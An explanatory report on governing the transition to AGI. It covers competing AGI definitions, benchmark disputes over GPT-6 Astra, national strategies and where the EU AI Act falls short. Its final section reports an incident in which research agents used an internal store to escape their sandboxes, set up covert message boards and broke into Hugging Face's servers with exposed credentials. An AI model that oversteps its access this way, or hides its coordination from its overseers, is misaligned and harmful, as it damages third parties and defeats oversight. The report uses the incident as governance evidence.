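# Governing the Transition from Narrow AI to Artificial General Intelligence

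## What narrow AI, general AI and a transition between them mean

Governing the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) means making rules and institutions for a period in which AI systems change from bounded tools under human direction into general systems that can do most cognitive work on their own. Interest in the subject grew out of a complaint, set out in *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* by the Millennium Project, a futures-research organisation, that most AI governance today targets narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and that AGI has no dedicated international framework like those for nuclear energy and civil aviation. The organisation's head, Jerome Glenn, has raised the complaint at the United Nations, where he chaired an expert panel on AGI. Whether he is right depends partly on what "narrow" and "general" mean, and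 people in the field use both words in several ways.

### The terms

A narrow AI system does one task or a bounded set of tasks. "Narrow" describes the system's range, not how well it performs. For example, AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence better than any human can, but it cannot write a letter.

A general-purpose AI is a model that people can use for many tasks, whether or not it amounts to AGI. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September 2026, is one. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, shows the same model filling in a US tax form, formatting a legal document, working on a circuit board and developing a game.

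AGI is AI that equals or surpasses human performance on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans across nearly all of them. These are working definitions, and there are many others, especially for AGI. Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997, in an article on military technologies. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), lists nine prominent definitions. Some are based on consciousness or likeness to the brain, and others on the ability to learn new tasks. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". A legal duty that began "when AGI exists"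 would therefore start on a different date under each definition.

### Kinds, stages and levels

The Millennium Project sorts AI into three kinds: narrow, general and super. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a paper from around the time of ChatGPT's release, Glenn describes narrow AI as applications that each have one purpose. AGI, in his account, solves new problems without advance programming, gathers its own information (it can telephone people and interview them) and keeps editing its own code to become steadily more intelligent. Humans still set AGI's goals, but superintelligence sets its own, independently of human awareness or understanding. The distinction between general and super AI therefore depends on control at least as much as on ability.

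Even then, some systems did not fit, so Glenn added a "gray area" for programs such as Gato, a single DeepMind network that could perform 604 tasks, from captioning images to stacking blocks with a robot arm. He also put ChatGPT there and warned readers not to confuse general-purpose AI with AGI. Most of the systems that policymakers now argue about belong in that gray area.

In slides for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, keeps the three kinds and divides AGI into stages:

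- **Early AGI** equals or surpasses human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks. Glenn notes that by this definition some people think it has already arrived.
- **Mid AGI** rewrites its own code and improves itself recursively. He thinks this possible in two to five years, and warns that without regulation people might be unable to turn such a system off.
- **Later AGI** is the passage to a superintelligence beyond human control.

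Dividing AGI into stages lets less capable systems qualify. The ability to rewrite its own code was part of what made a system AGI in the older paper, but in 2026 it marks only the middle stage. A treaty that used "AGI" in the older sense would not apply until machines could improve themselves, while one that used the newer sense might already apply to products on sale.

Morris and colleagues instead grade AI systems on two scales, performance (how well they do tasks) and generality (how wide a range of tasks they can do), much as engineers grade driving automation.

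| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none | calculator software | crowd work such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | early rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
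| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold | none (this would be superintelligence) |

A general system is rated at a level only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a skill or knowing when to ask for help. From level 2 upwards, systems are compared with people who have the relevant skill. For English writing, that means adults who are fluent and literate in English. The levels measure what a system can do, regardless of how it does it or whether anyone has deployed it. The grid also explains much of the misunderstanding about AGI. Morris and colleagues place Legg's idea of AGI at about level 2 and OpenAI's labour-replacement threshold nearer level 4, so two people can use "AGI" for systems two levels apart.

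The scheme has weaknesses as the basis for a rule. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose several grades of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such schemes, reports their objection that Morris and colleagues allow only two values for breadth, narrow or general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or their benchmarks, and that revision remains tied to the laboratory that wrote them. A regulator who adopted the levels as they stand would leave part of the definition to a company whose own products the levels would classify.

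DeepMind's follow-up, by Burnell and colleagues, replaces the single grade with a profile. It proposes testing a system on ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, metacognition and social cognition, and plotting the results against human scores. The human scores come from a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This standard differs from one based on skilled adults and is often lower, since a system could draft a contract better than the median adult but worse than the median lawyer.

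### One model under several definitions

Whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI depends on how AGI is defined and tested. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented the model as the likely onset of AGI, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words quoted in the title. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived with Astra (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Huang had already announced AGI in March, months before Astra's release (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists.

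The result that OpenAI's supporters cite most comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, model the rules, and plan. Humans can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, the foundation that made the benchmark, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also by ARC Prize, gives GPT-6 Astra two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

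The difference comes from the harness, the software that controls a model's tools and memory. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compress long histories. With the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7%, well above its best result in the Standard harness. Headlines therefore overstated the gain when they compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large gain.

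ARC Prize also measured how much experience Astra needed. It tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than that baseline on 96% of levels. This finding matters more than the raw score because ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines. The foundation nonetheless wrote that it is "not claiming that it is AGI". Its games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most real-world situations. An expert consulted by Information Age similarly objected that the benchmark measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which are a small part of what people mean by general intelligence.

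Astra looks much weaker on some other tests. According to OpenAI's own figures, listed by the AGI Society, it scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics problems), but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam (professional work in many steps) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The Next Web also reports independent tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, in which Astra did worse than its predecessor on banking support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long texts. Few of these scores come with a human percentile, so they are better evidence that Astra's abilities are uneven than that it falls short of people.

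The definitions now give different verdicts on Astra:

- Under Glenn's older division it falls in the grey area. It is far too broad for narrow AI, and to be AGI it would have to keep rewriting its own code.
- Under his 2026 stages it has a fair claim to be early AGI, for which matching humans in "diverse" tasks is enough.
- On the DeepMind grid it is at least level 1. Level 2 requires the median skilled adult's performance on most cognitive tasks, and nobody has the standard set of tasks that would settle the matter. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.
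- Under OpenAI's charter the question is open. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) noted in late October that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of economically valuable work.
- Under ARC Prize's definition the evidence falls short, in the judgement of the people who wrote the definition.

Outside opinion is split in the same way. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accepts the AGI label and accuses sceptics of moving the goalposts. It also quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

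Astra is better than nearly all humans at some kinds of work and unreliable at others, so neither "narrow" nor "general" describes it well, and it would be a mistake to place it halfway between them. The transition may therefore have no single date. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), participants in a forum at the US Capitol in September 2025 concluded from the confusion over these categories that policy should define advanced AI by particular capabilities, such as automating research or working alone for long periods, and not by any one benchmark.

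### Where capabilities stood in late 2026

Newer models overtook Astra within weeks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced a successor and a cheaper companion model on 17 November. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives the scores on Artificial Analysis's general index at that point: 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. GPT-6.2 Sol, at 57, matched September's Astra for about a sixth of the cost per task ($1.01 against $6.24). At that rate, a rule that covers only the most expensive systems would soon miss cheaper ones with the same level of ability.

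OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it is the company's first public model with that rating, and both new models are rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. On 30 November, Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu had said Google's models increasingly help to develop their successors, and that Google would keep human oversight of the process because of concerns about losing control. This is a move towards Glenn's middle stage, in which the system rewrites itself, but still some way short of it.

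The scientific claims of that month need more caution. Inc. Russia reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The original proof ran to more than 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. By 27 November a specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had completed a series of technical checks, and the main ones succeeded, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for a solution, had not recognised the proof. Inc. Russia also reports that Legg, one of the people who coined the term AGI, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, so he still placed it in the future. Everyday usefulness also rose unevenly. The commentator thezvi, in *AI #197*,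 found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but in many respects less useful.

Governments therefore have to decide how to treat systems that some of their own developers call AGI, which they did not have to do when most AI strategies were new. Whether AGI has arrived is still unsettled.

### What a governance gap would be

Governance covers more than law. Parliaments pass statutes, bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization publish technical standards, and agencies inspect, license and fine. States sign binding treaties with one another, and companies make rules for themselves, such as OpenAI's risk ratings. Glenn's statement that all this was made for narrow AI contains three claims, and each could be false even if the others are true.

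The coverage claim is that the texts do not discuss AGI. A single strategy, commission report or law would refute the strong form, that governments have ignored the subject, if it described systems with human ability across most cognitive tasks and asked someone to do something about them. Testing the weaker form, that *most* texts ignore it, requires a count. Searching for the word will mislead in either case, because a passing mention of AGI should count for less than serious treatment of the problem under another name. Glenn himself found no mention of AGI in China's 2017 AI development plan, but read phrases such as "strong generalization capabilities" as pointing to it. His slides also cite a remark by Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, that the panel has no working group on AGI but does have one that studies misalignment, in which AI pursues aims its makers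 did not intend.

The instruments claim is that existing rules would not work on AGI even where their wording covers it. Glenn's best example is the audit. An inspector can check a company's accounts once a year because the accounts don't change afterwards, but a system that rewrites its own code could invalidate its certificate the next day. A more modest example is a hypothetical law imposing duties on any model that scores above 80% on ARC-AGI-3, which would cover Astra in one harness but not in the other. Refuting the instruments claim would require applying a rule already in force to a general and autonomous system and showing that the duties remain definite, that somebody can carry them out, and that doing so reduces the danger.

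The institutions claim is that no body has the authority to act. To refute it, one would have to name an organisation with a legal mandate over general systems, the means to find out what developers are building, and the power to stop them or compel changes. The most convincing evidence would be a decision that a developer obeyed against its own wishes. Formal authority alone would not be enough, because an agency can hold wide powers and still have no staff able to test a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems of the day). Panelists at the Capitol forum thought that the US government lacked the institutional capacity to respond effectively to more general and autonomous systems.

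## What national strategies and security commissions said about general AI

Governments wrote about general AI, in some cases years before ChatGPT, but most official texts appear to ignore it. Officials who mentioned it usually gave it a paragraph or less and seldom asked anyone to do much about it.

### The US National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise on AI and national defence. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and it published its final report in March 2021. According to the commission's *Preface*, Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners, who were technologists, business executives, academics and national security professionals. They reached consensus on a report of 16 chapters, with separate "Blueprints for Action" for the departments that would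 have to act.

Congress also supplied a definition of AI, which the commissioners reprinted in a note to the Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*. It has five parts:

- a system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learns from experience and improves with data;
- a system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
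- a system meant to think or act like a human, including cognitive architectures and neural networks;
- a set of techniques, including machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task;
- a system meant to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that achieves goals by perceiving, planning, reasoning, learning, communicating, deciding and acting.

Nothing in this list limits a system to one task, so the definition would easily cover an AGI. It would also cover a spam filter that learns from examples, so the definition gives an agency no reason to treat general AI differently from any other software that learns.

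None of the main recommendations in the executive summary of the Commission's *Final Report* mentions general AI. The commissioners asked the Defense Department to be ready to use AI widely by 2025. They wanted Congress to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, but the summary does not reserve any of that money for general AI. They also proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council under the Vice President, a national academy to train digital staff for government, and a strategy for staying at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. On risk, they asked the United States to affirm publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, to seek the same promise from Russia and China, and to work on international standards for autonomous weapons, though not a ban.

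The Commission's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) discusses general AI in a single paragraph of its background chapter, under the heading "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence". Like the published version, it opens with the observation that AI has shown narrow and deep competence that differs fundamentally from what humans can do. It then lists three human abilities that the AI of the day lacked: learning without explicit supervision, carrying skills from one task to another, and building up and reasoning with a great deal of common sense.

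The commissioners then noted that "some researchers" used the term AGI for the goal of extending AI beyond "narrow, vertical wedges of expertise". They described a disagreement over whether human-like generality would come from specific breakthroughs or from extending one skill after another. Either way, they thought it would require significant progress in several lines of research, including new methods of learning and common-sense reasoning. They expected an enormous economic, social and security impact if anyone succeeded. As evidence that people were pursuing AGI, they cited two online articles listing companies that worked on it.

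In the draft passage, the commissioners made only one request, at the end of the paragraph. They wrote that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but that the United States should not shy away from studying more human-like systems and working to achieve them. The passage contains no request to watch for the arrival of general AI, test for it or prepare rules. Theest thing to a safeguard is in the previous paragraph, where the commissioners expected research on reasoning to make AI easier to explain and its biases easier to detect, and so to make "these more general AI technologies" more trustworthy.

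In its advice on testing, the Commission also assumed that each system would have a limited set of uses. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* called for "an entirely new type" of testing and evaluation, monitoring of systems while they run, and a senior official responsible for AI in each national security agency. These measures could help with a general system, but the paper also suggested that experts explore labels stating the "narrow task/mission" for which a system was designed and tested, with fresh testing whenever someone used it in a different setting. Such a label suits an image classifier on a drone, but for a model that the same office uses to write code, summarise intelligence and plan logistics, it would have to list every possible task or none at all.

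The commissioners could not have overlooked AGI, because three research and advocacy groups had raised it in September 2020 in response to their request for public comment. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Future of Life Institute and Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence wrote in *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020) that the possible advent of AGI "in coming years or decades warrants particular attention". The commissioners' draft, which followed about four months later, referred only to decades.

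All three groups worked on dangers from advanced AI, but their comment, which makes more than a dozen recommendations, mentions AGI in only one sentence. That sentence is part of a proposal that intelligence agencies give emerging technologies more weight in their forecasts. Elsewhere the groups endorsed the principle that each military AI system should have an "explicit, well-defined domain of use", which, like the Commission's labels, is a rule for narrow AI. Their most useful proposal for general systems, although it didn't mention them, was to give AI directives review and expiry dates from the start, because guidance would go out of date quickly and agencies are slow to revise it.

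### Other governments and international bodies

The Obama White House addressed the subject five years before the Commission did, in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It distinguished "General AI" from narrow AI and agreed with the prevailing view among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It saw little need to act on fears of superintelligence because, whether or not they were justified, the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same: tackle present problems of safety, security and privacy, and fund research on longer-term capabilities. It also asked a government subcommittee to track milestones in AI progress and report on them to senior officials. The request was modest, but in asking someone to monitor progress it went further than the Commission's draft passage.

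Germany's 2018 national AI strategy is the clearest case of a text deliberately written for narrow AI. The federal government distinguished "strong" AI, which would equal or exceed human intellect, from "weak" AI, which solves specific problems, and explicitly based its policy on the weak kind.

China's case is harder to classify. The State Council issued its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* on 20 July 2017, and DigiChina published its *Full Translation* (2017) within two weeks. The plan is mostly an industrial strategy, with a goal of world leadership in AI by 2030. Glenn reads its phrases on generalisation as a hint at AGI, which is reasonable but not conclusive, because research on systems that generalise well would be useful both to someone who wanted AGI and to someone who only wanted better image recognition. The plan also called for laws, ethical norms and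 the capacity to assess the safety of AI, but it did not tie any of them to general systems.

The United Kingdom is the best counterexample, and it is enough on its own to refute the strong claim. In its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021, before ChatGPT was released, the government wrote that it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". It told its Office for AI to coordinate an assessment of long-term AI safety across departments, and it promised to work with defence officials and leading researchers on what the public sector could do to prevent catastrophe. These duties were light, however, because the strategy created no power over developers and the assessment was not binding. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023, but by then ChatGPT had changed the politics of the subject, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier commitment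 contributed.

International principles mostly avoid the distinction between narrow and general AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024, partly in response to general-purpose models. The principles do not mention AGI, but the revision added a provision that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down AI systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its 193 member states adopted in 2021, does not mention AGI either. It offers no single definition of AI, on the grounds that any definition would need to change with the technology. It rules out legal personality for AI systems and says that humans should not cede life-and-death decisions to them.

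These points count against a simple reading of the gap. A duty to keep a shutdown mechanism matters more for a system that acts alone for days than for a spam filter, whatever the drafters intended. But the principles are not binding, and they leave open who would have to show that a shutdown would work on a system that could resist it.

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, comes closest to a plan for responding if AI's risks grow. Its seven recommendations include the scientific panel that Bengio now co-chairs, a regular policy dialogue between governments, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. None of them is specific to AGI. The advisers considered recommending an international AI agency and decided against it, but added that states might need a stronger institution, with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks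 became more serious and more concentrated. They did not specify how serious the risks would have to be or who would make that judgment.

### AGI as a capability to acquire

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made AGI the subject of the first recommendation in its annual report to Congress on relations with China. As Rinko (2024) reported in *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems*, the commissioners wanted Congress to fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, so that the United States would reach AGI before China. They defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains.

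This recommendation shows that counting mentions of AGI can be a misleading way to measure the governance gap. It is the most AGI-focused official document of its time by that count, but it treats AGI as a prize. It proposes public money, contracts and priority access to resources and sets no limits on what the programme may build, so a government could follow it in full and still have no means of controlling the result.

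The 2021 Commission had also told the United States to work towards general AI, but with less urgency, because its members thought general AI was decades away. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that grew out of the Commission, soon dropped that estimate. In a January 2025 memo, it expected "the next level of AGI" that same year and called AGI an economy-shaping technology that the United States must lead (SCSP, 2025). It judged that American companies had the better models for the moment but that China's system was better organised to pursue AGI, in national ambition, adoption and infrastructure.

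The forecast shifted from decades to months partly because the definition changed. SCSP cited the DeepMind levels, which include even ChatGPT, so "the next level" did not have to mean a machine equal to humans at everything. The Commission's draft had described a wider gap, between task-specific systems and human learning, transfer of skills and common sense. Even so, within four years, people from the same institutional line went from forecasting general AI in the distant future to forecasting it in the current year. Their advice that government should pursue general AI changed much less.

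The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) does not mention AGI. It directs federal experts to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and it calls for research into how to interpret and control AI systems. These measures would apply to a model whether or not anyone calls it AGI. Two months later, however, the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, one of the three groups behind the 2020 comment, convened the forum on AGI at the Capitol. Its agenda included warning signs of more general and autonomous systems.

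In April 2023, China's Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* and vigilance about the risks. The phrase is the standard Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, so translating it as "AGI" may overstate what the Politburo said. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 focuses on use, with targets for new intelligent devices and AI agents to exceed 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Officials could meet these targets by spreading general-purpose AI through the economy, without deciding what to do about AGI.

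| Document | Year | AGI named? | What its drafters proposed for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* | 2016 | Yes, as "General AI" | Track milestones and fund long-term research |
| China, *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* | 2017 | No, on Glenn's reading | Nothing by name; research on strong generalisation |
| Germany, national AI strategy | 2018 | Yes, as "strong" AI | Nothing; the government chose to address "weak" AI |
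| OECD AI principles | 2019, revised 2024 | No | Nothing specific; override and shutdown for any AI |
| US National Security Commission on AI, draft final report | 2021 | Yes | Study it and work towards it |
| UK, *National AI Strategy* | 2021 | Yes | Assess long-term risk and ways to prevent catastrophe |
| UNESCO, *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* | 2021 | No | Nothing specific; limits on delegation to any AI |
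| Chinese Politburo statement | 2023 | Yes, in an ambiguous term | Develop it and guard against risks |
| UN advisory body, *Governing AI for Humanity* | 2024 | Not in its recommendations | Consider a stronger institution if risks grow |
| US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, annual report | 2024 | Yes, in its first recommendation | Fund a national programme to acquire it |
| US, *America's AI Action Plan* | 2025 | No | Nothing by name; evaluate frontier models, research control |
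| China, "AI Plus" policy | 2025 | Not among its targets | Nothing by name; spread AI through the economy |

These documents were prominent ones, not a random sample, so the proportions are weak evidence about the dozens of national strategies that exist. About half name AGI in some form. Only three, the White House report of 2016, the UK strategy and the Politburo statement, also call for watching for it or guarding against its dangers, and none of the three puts a duty on developers. Glenn was wrong that such documents are silent on AGI, but roughly right that they offer little of substance on it.

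### Why the early texts stopped at narrow AI

The National Security Commission's legal mandate explains why its report is about defence and competition, but not why the main recommendations leave out general AI. In section 1051 of the defence authorisation act for 2019, the U.S. Congress told the Commission to consider the evolution of AI, an "appropriate mechanism for managing such technology" in national security and defence, and anything else the commissioners thought relevant to the common defence. The three groups that wrote to the Commission in 2020 cited considering the evolution of AI as one of its core duties. A government drafting its own national strategy had even fewer limits on its subject.

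In April 2018 the Congressional Research Service (2018), which advises members of Congress, noted that researchers had no commonly accepted definition of AI and that the US government had no official one. If officials could not agree on what AI was, they would have had more trouble defining AGI, and this may have discouraged drafters from writing about it. No strong evidence documents that effect, and the inference is not a strong one, because Congress settled on a five-part definition of AI within months and the British government wrote about AGI without waiting for agreement on what it meant.

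Fear of seeming speculative is also an inference, though a plausible one. No commissioner appears to have given it as a reason, and people rarely do. But White House officials in 2016 described the longer-term risks as speculative. The 2020 comment had only one sentence on AGI, although its sponsors cared a great deal about the subject, which suggests that they expected sceptical readers. Some members of the Commission also knew the arguments. One of them, Jason Matheny, had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where researchers studied the risks of superintelligence. But 15 commissioners had to agree on the text, and groups that need consensus tend to cut whatever a few members find far-fetched. It is equally possible that most of them thought AGI was a long way off.

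The state of the evidence is one documented reason for how national strategies and security commissions treated general AI. In a note to its background chapter, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence listed the faults of machine learning at the time. Systems trained for narrow tasks did poorly on related ones, needed large amounts of labelled data, picked up biases from it and were hard to interpret. The 2021 report of AI100, a long-running Stanford study of the field, similarly placed most work in one promising area, programs that learn by writing other programs, "squarely" in the category of narrow AI.

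The evidence was less one-sided than "decades away" implies. In the same chapter, the commissioners wrote that forecasting AI is difficult, and that five years earlier few people would have predicted systems able to write text almost indistinguishable from human prose. They cited the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, an early general-purpose model that could attempt many tasks from a few examples without retraining. The Commission's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* even quoted Henry Kissinger on the need to act before knowledge is complete. The long expected wait was a fair reason to rank AGI below other problems, but a poor one for proposing no way to notice if the wait turned out to be shorter, especially since the White House had in 2016 suggested tracking milestones.

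The best documented reason is the commissioners' focus on present uses of AI. They wrote that the United States had entered "the age of deployed AI", and nearly all their recommendations follow from that. They worried about deepfakes, automated cyberattacks, the military's slow adoption of software, and China, which they thought could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. Even their critics, in the 2020 comment, urged more work on present problems such as climate change and pandemics, when Covid-19 had already killed more than 200,000 Americans.

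Limited attention was not the only reason for this. The White House had argued in 2016 that working on current risks is the best preparation for later ones, because it builds skills and institutions that governments will need anyway. If that is right, a strategy that never mentions AGI could still prepare a country for it quite well. The argument is clearly sound in part, since an agency that has learned to test image classifiers is better placed to test a general model than one that has tested nothing. But it depends on rules for narrow systems still working for systems that have no fixed task and act for long periods without human direction.

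## Where rules written for narrow AI stop working, and what newer laws add

Rules written for narrow AI tend to make five assumptions: that someone knows in advance what the system is for, that it can hurt people only after its maker releases it, that it stays as it was when tested, that a person carries out each act that matters, and that the regulator for one sector can see the whole risk. These assumptions are roughly true of a program that reads mammograms but often false of an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Since 2024, legislators have responded mainly by attaching duties to the model, or to the company that built it, instead of to the use. This has solved some of the five problems much better than others.

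### Uses that nobody chose in advance

A system is easiest to check when it has one purpose, because auditors know what to look for. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 813* (2026), describes a booking program that American Airlines extended to other airlines in the 1980s. An audit found that the program put American's own flights at the top of every search, even when they were longer or more expensive.

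The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts much the same idea into law. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. It requires disclosure for chatbots and synthetic media, and imposes no duties on most other uses. A system's risk category depends largely on its "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents.

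Suppose a company in Lyon buys a general office agent sold for administrative work. No special duties apply when the agent tidies spreadsheets. When it answers customers, they must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine. Then a manager asks it to help fill a vacancy, and it reads and ranks 300 applications. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use, which requires risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and assessment before sale. But the manager had not set out to buy a hiring system, and the maker had never offered the agent as one.

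The Act addresses this by making a business take over the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The Lyon company would then arguably have to document and assess a system that it did not build and cannot look inside. It might not notice the change in purpose, because the agent chose the ranking as one step in a larger job. The high-risk duties also do not apply yet. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. If the agent broke into another firm's server on Thursday to find a missing file, the use classes would not help, because nobody intended that use.

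A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, and its duties apply however a model is used. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below this threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

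If the Lyon agent runs on such a model, these duties bind the model's maker whether the agent is tidying spreadsheets or ranking applicants. The maker must find out whether the model can attack computer networks, even if no customer asked for that ability. According to the European Commission, most relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out one way to comply. The duties began in August 2025. However, the Commission could investigate, order corrections and impose fines only from 2 August 2026, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

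This addresses a real gap and is the best single answer to the claim that all AI law is for narrow systems. It does not help the Lyon applicants, because an unfair ranking of 300 people is not a systemic risk. Ordinary discrimination and data protection law would still apply, but the AI Act's own protection for them depends on its use classes, which fit a general agent badly. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, supports rules on illicit uses in principle, but concludes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that they can easily become onerous and that even good ones are not enough for advanced AI.

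### Harm before release

Product law generally begins to apply when a product reaches the market, and the AI Act likewise exempts research, testing and development before that point. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. In May and June OpenAI was training research models that it did not plan to release. It ran their actions in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes, many of which had no internet access. The sandboxes could reach Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and on 12 May an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May an agent had used the store to reach the internet. One team inside OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the staff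 who dealt with an Artifactory outage in early July did not know about the agents' message board there or understand its importance. They rebuilt the store, which happened to wipe the agents' messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, which OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards to find out what its models could do. Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. Agents that were stuck looked for answers elsewhere. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public web. By 12 July the agents had taken over several clusters of the company's servers and collected more credentials.

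Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, after the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network, and the company announced its role two days later. None of this improved the agents' scores. Most already had the correct answers, but they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found them.

The model mainly responsible, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, was for internal use only. A rule that applies only once a model is released would not have covered it.

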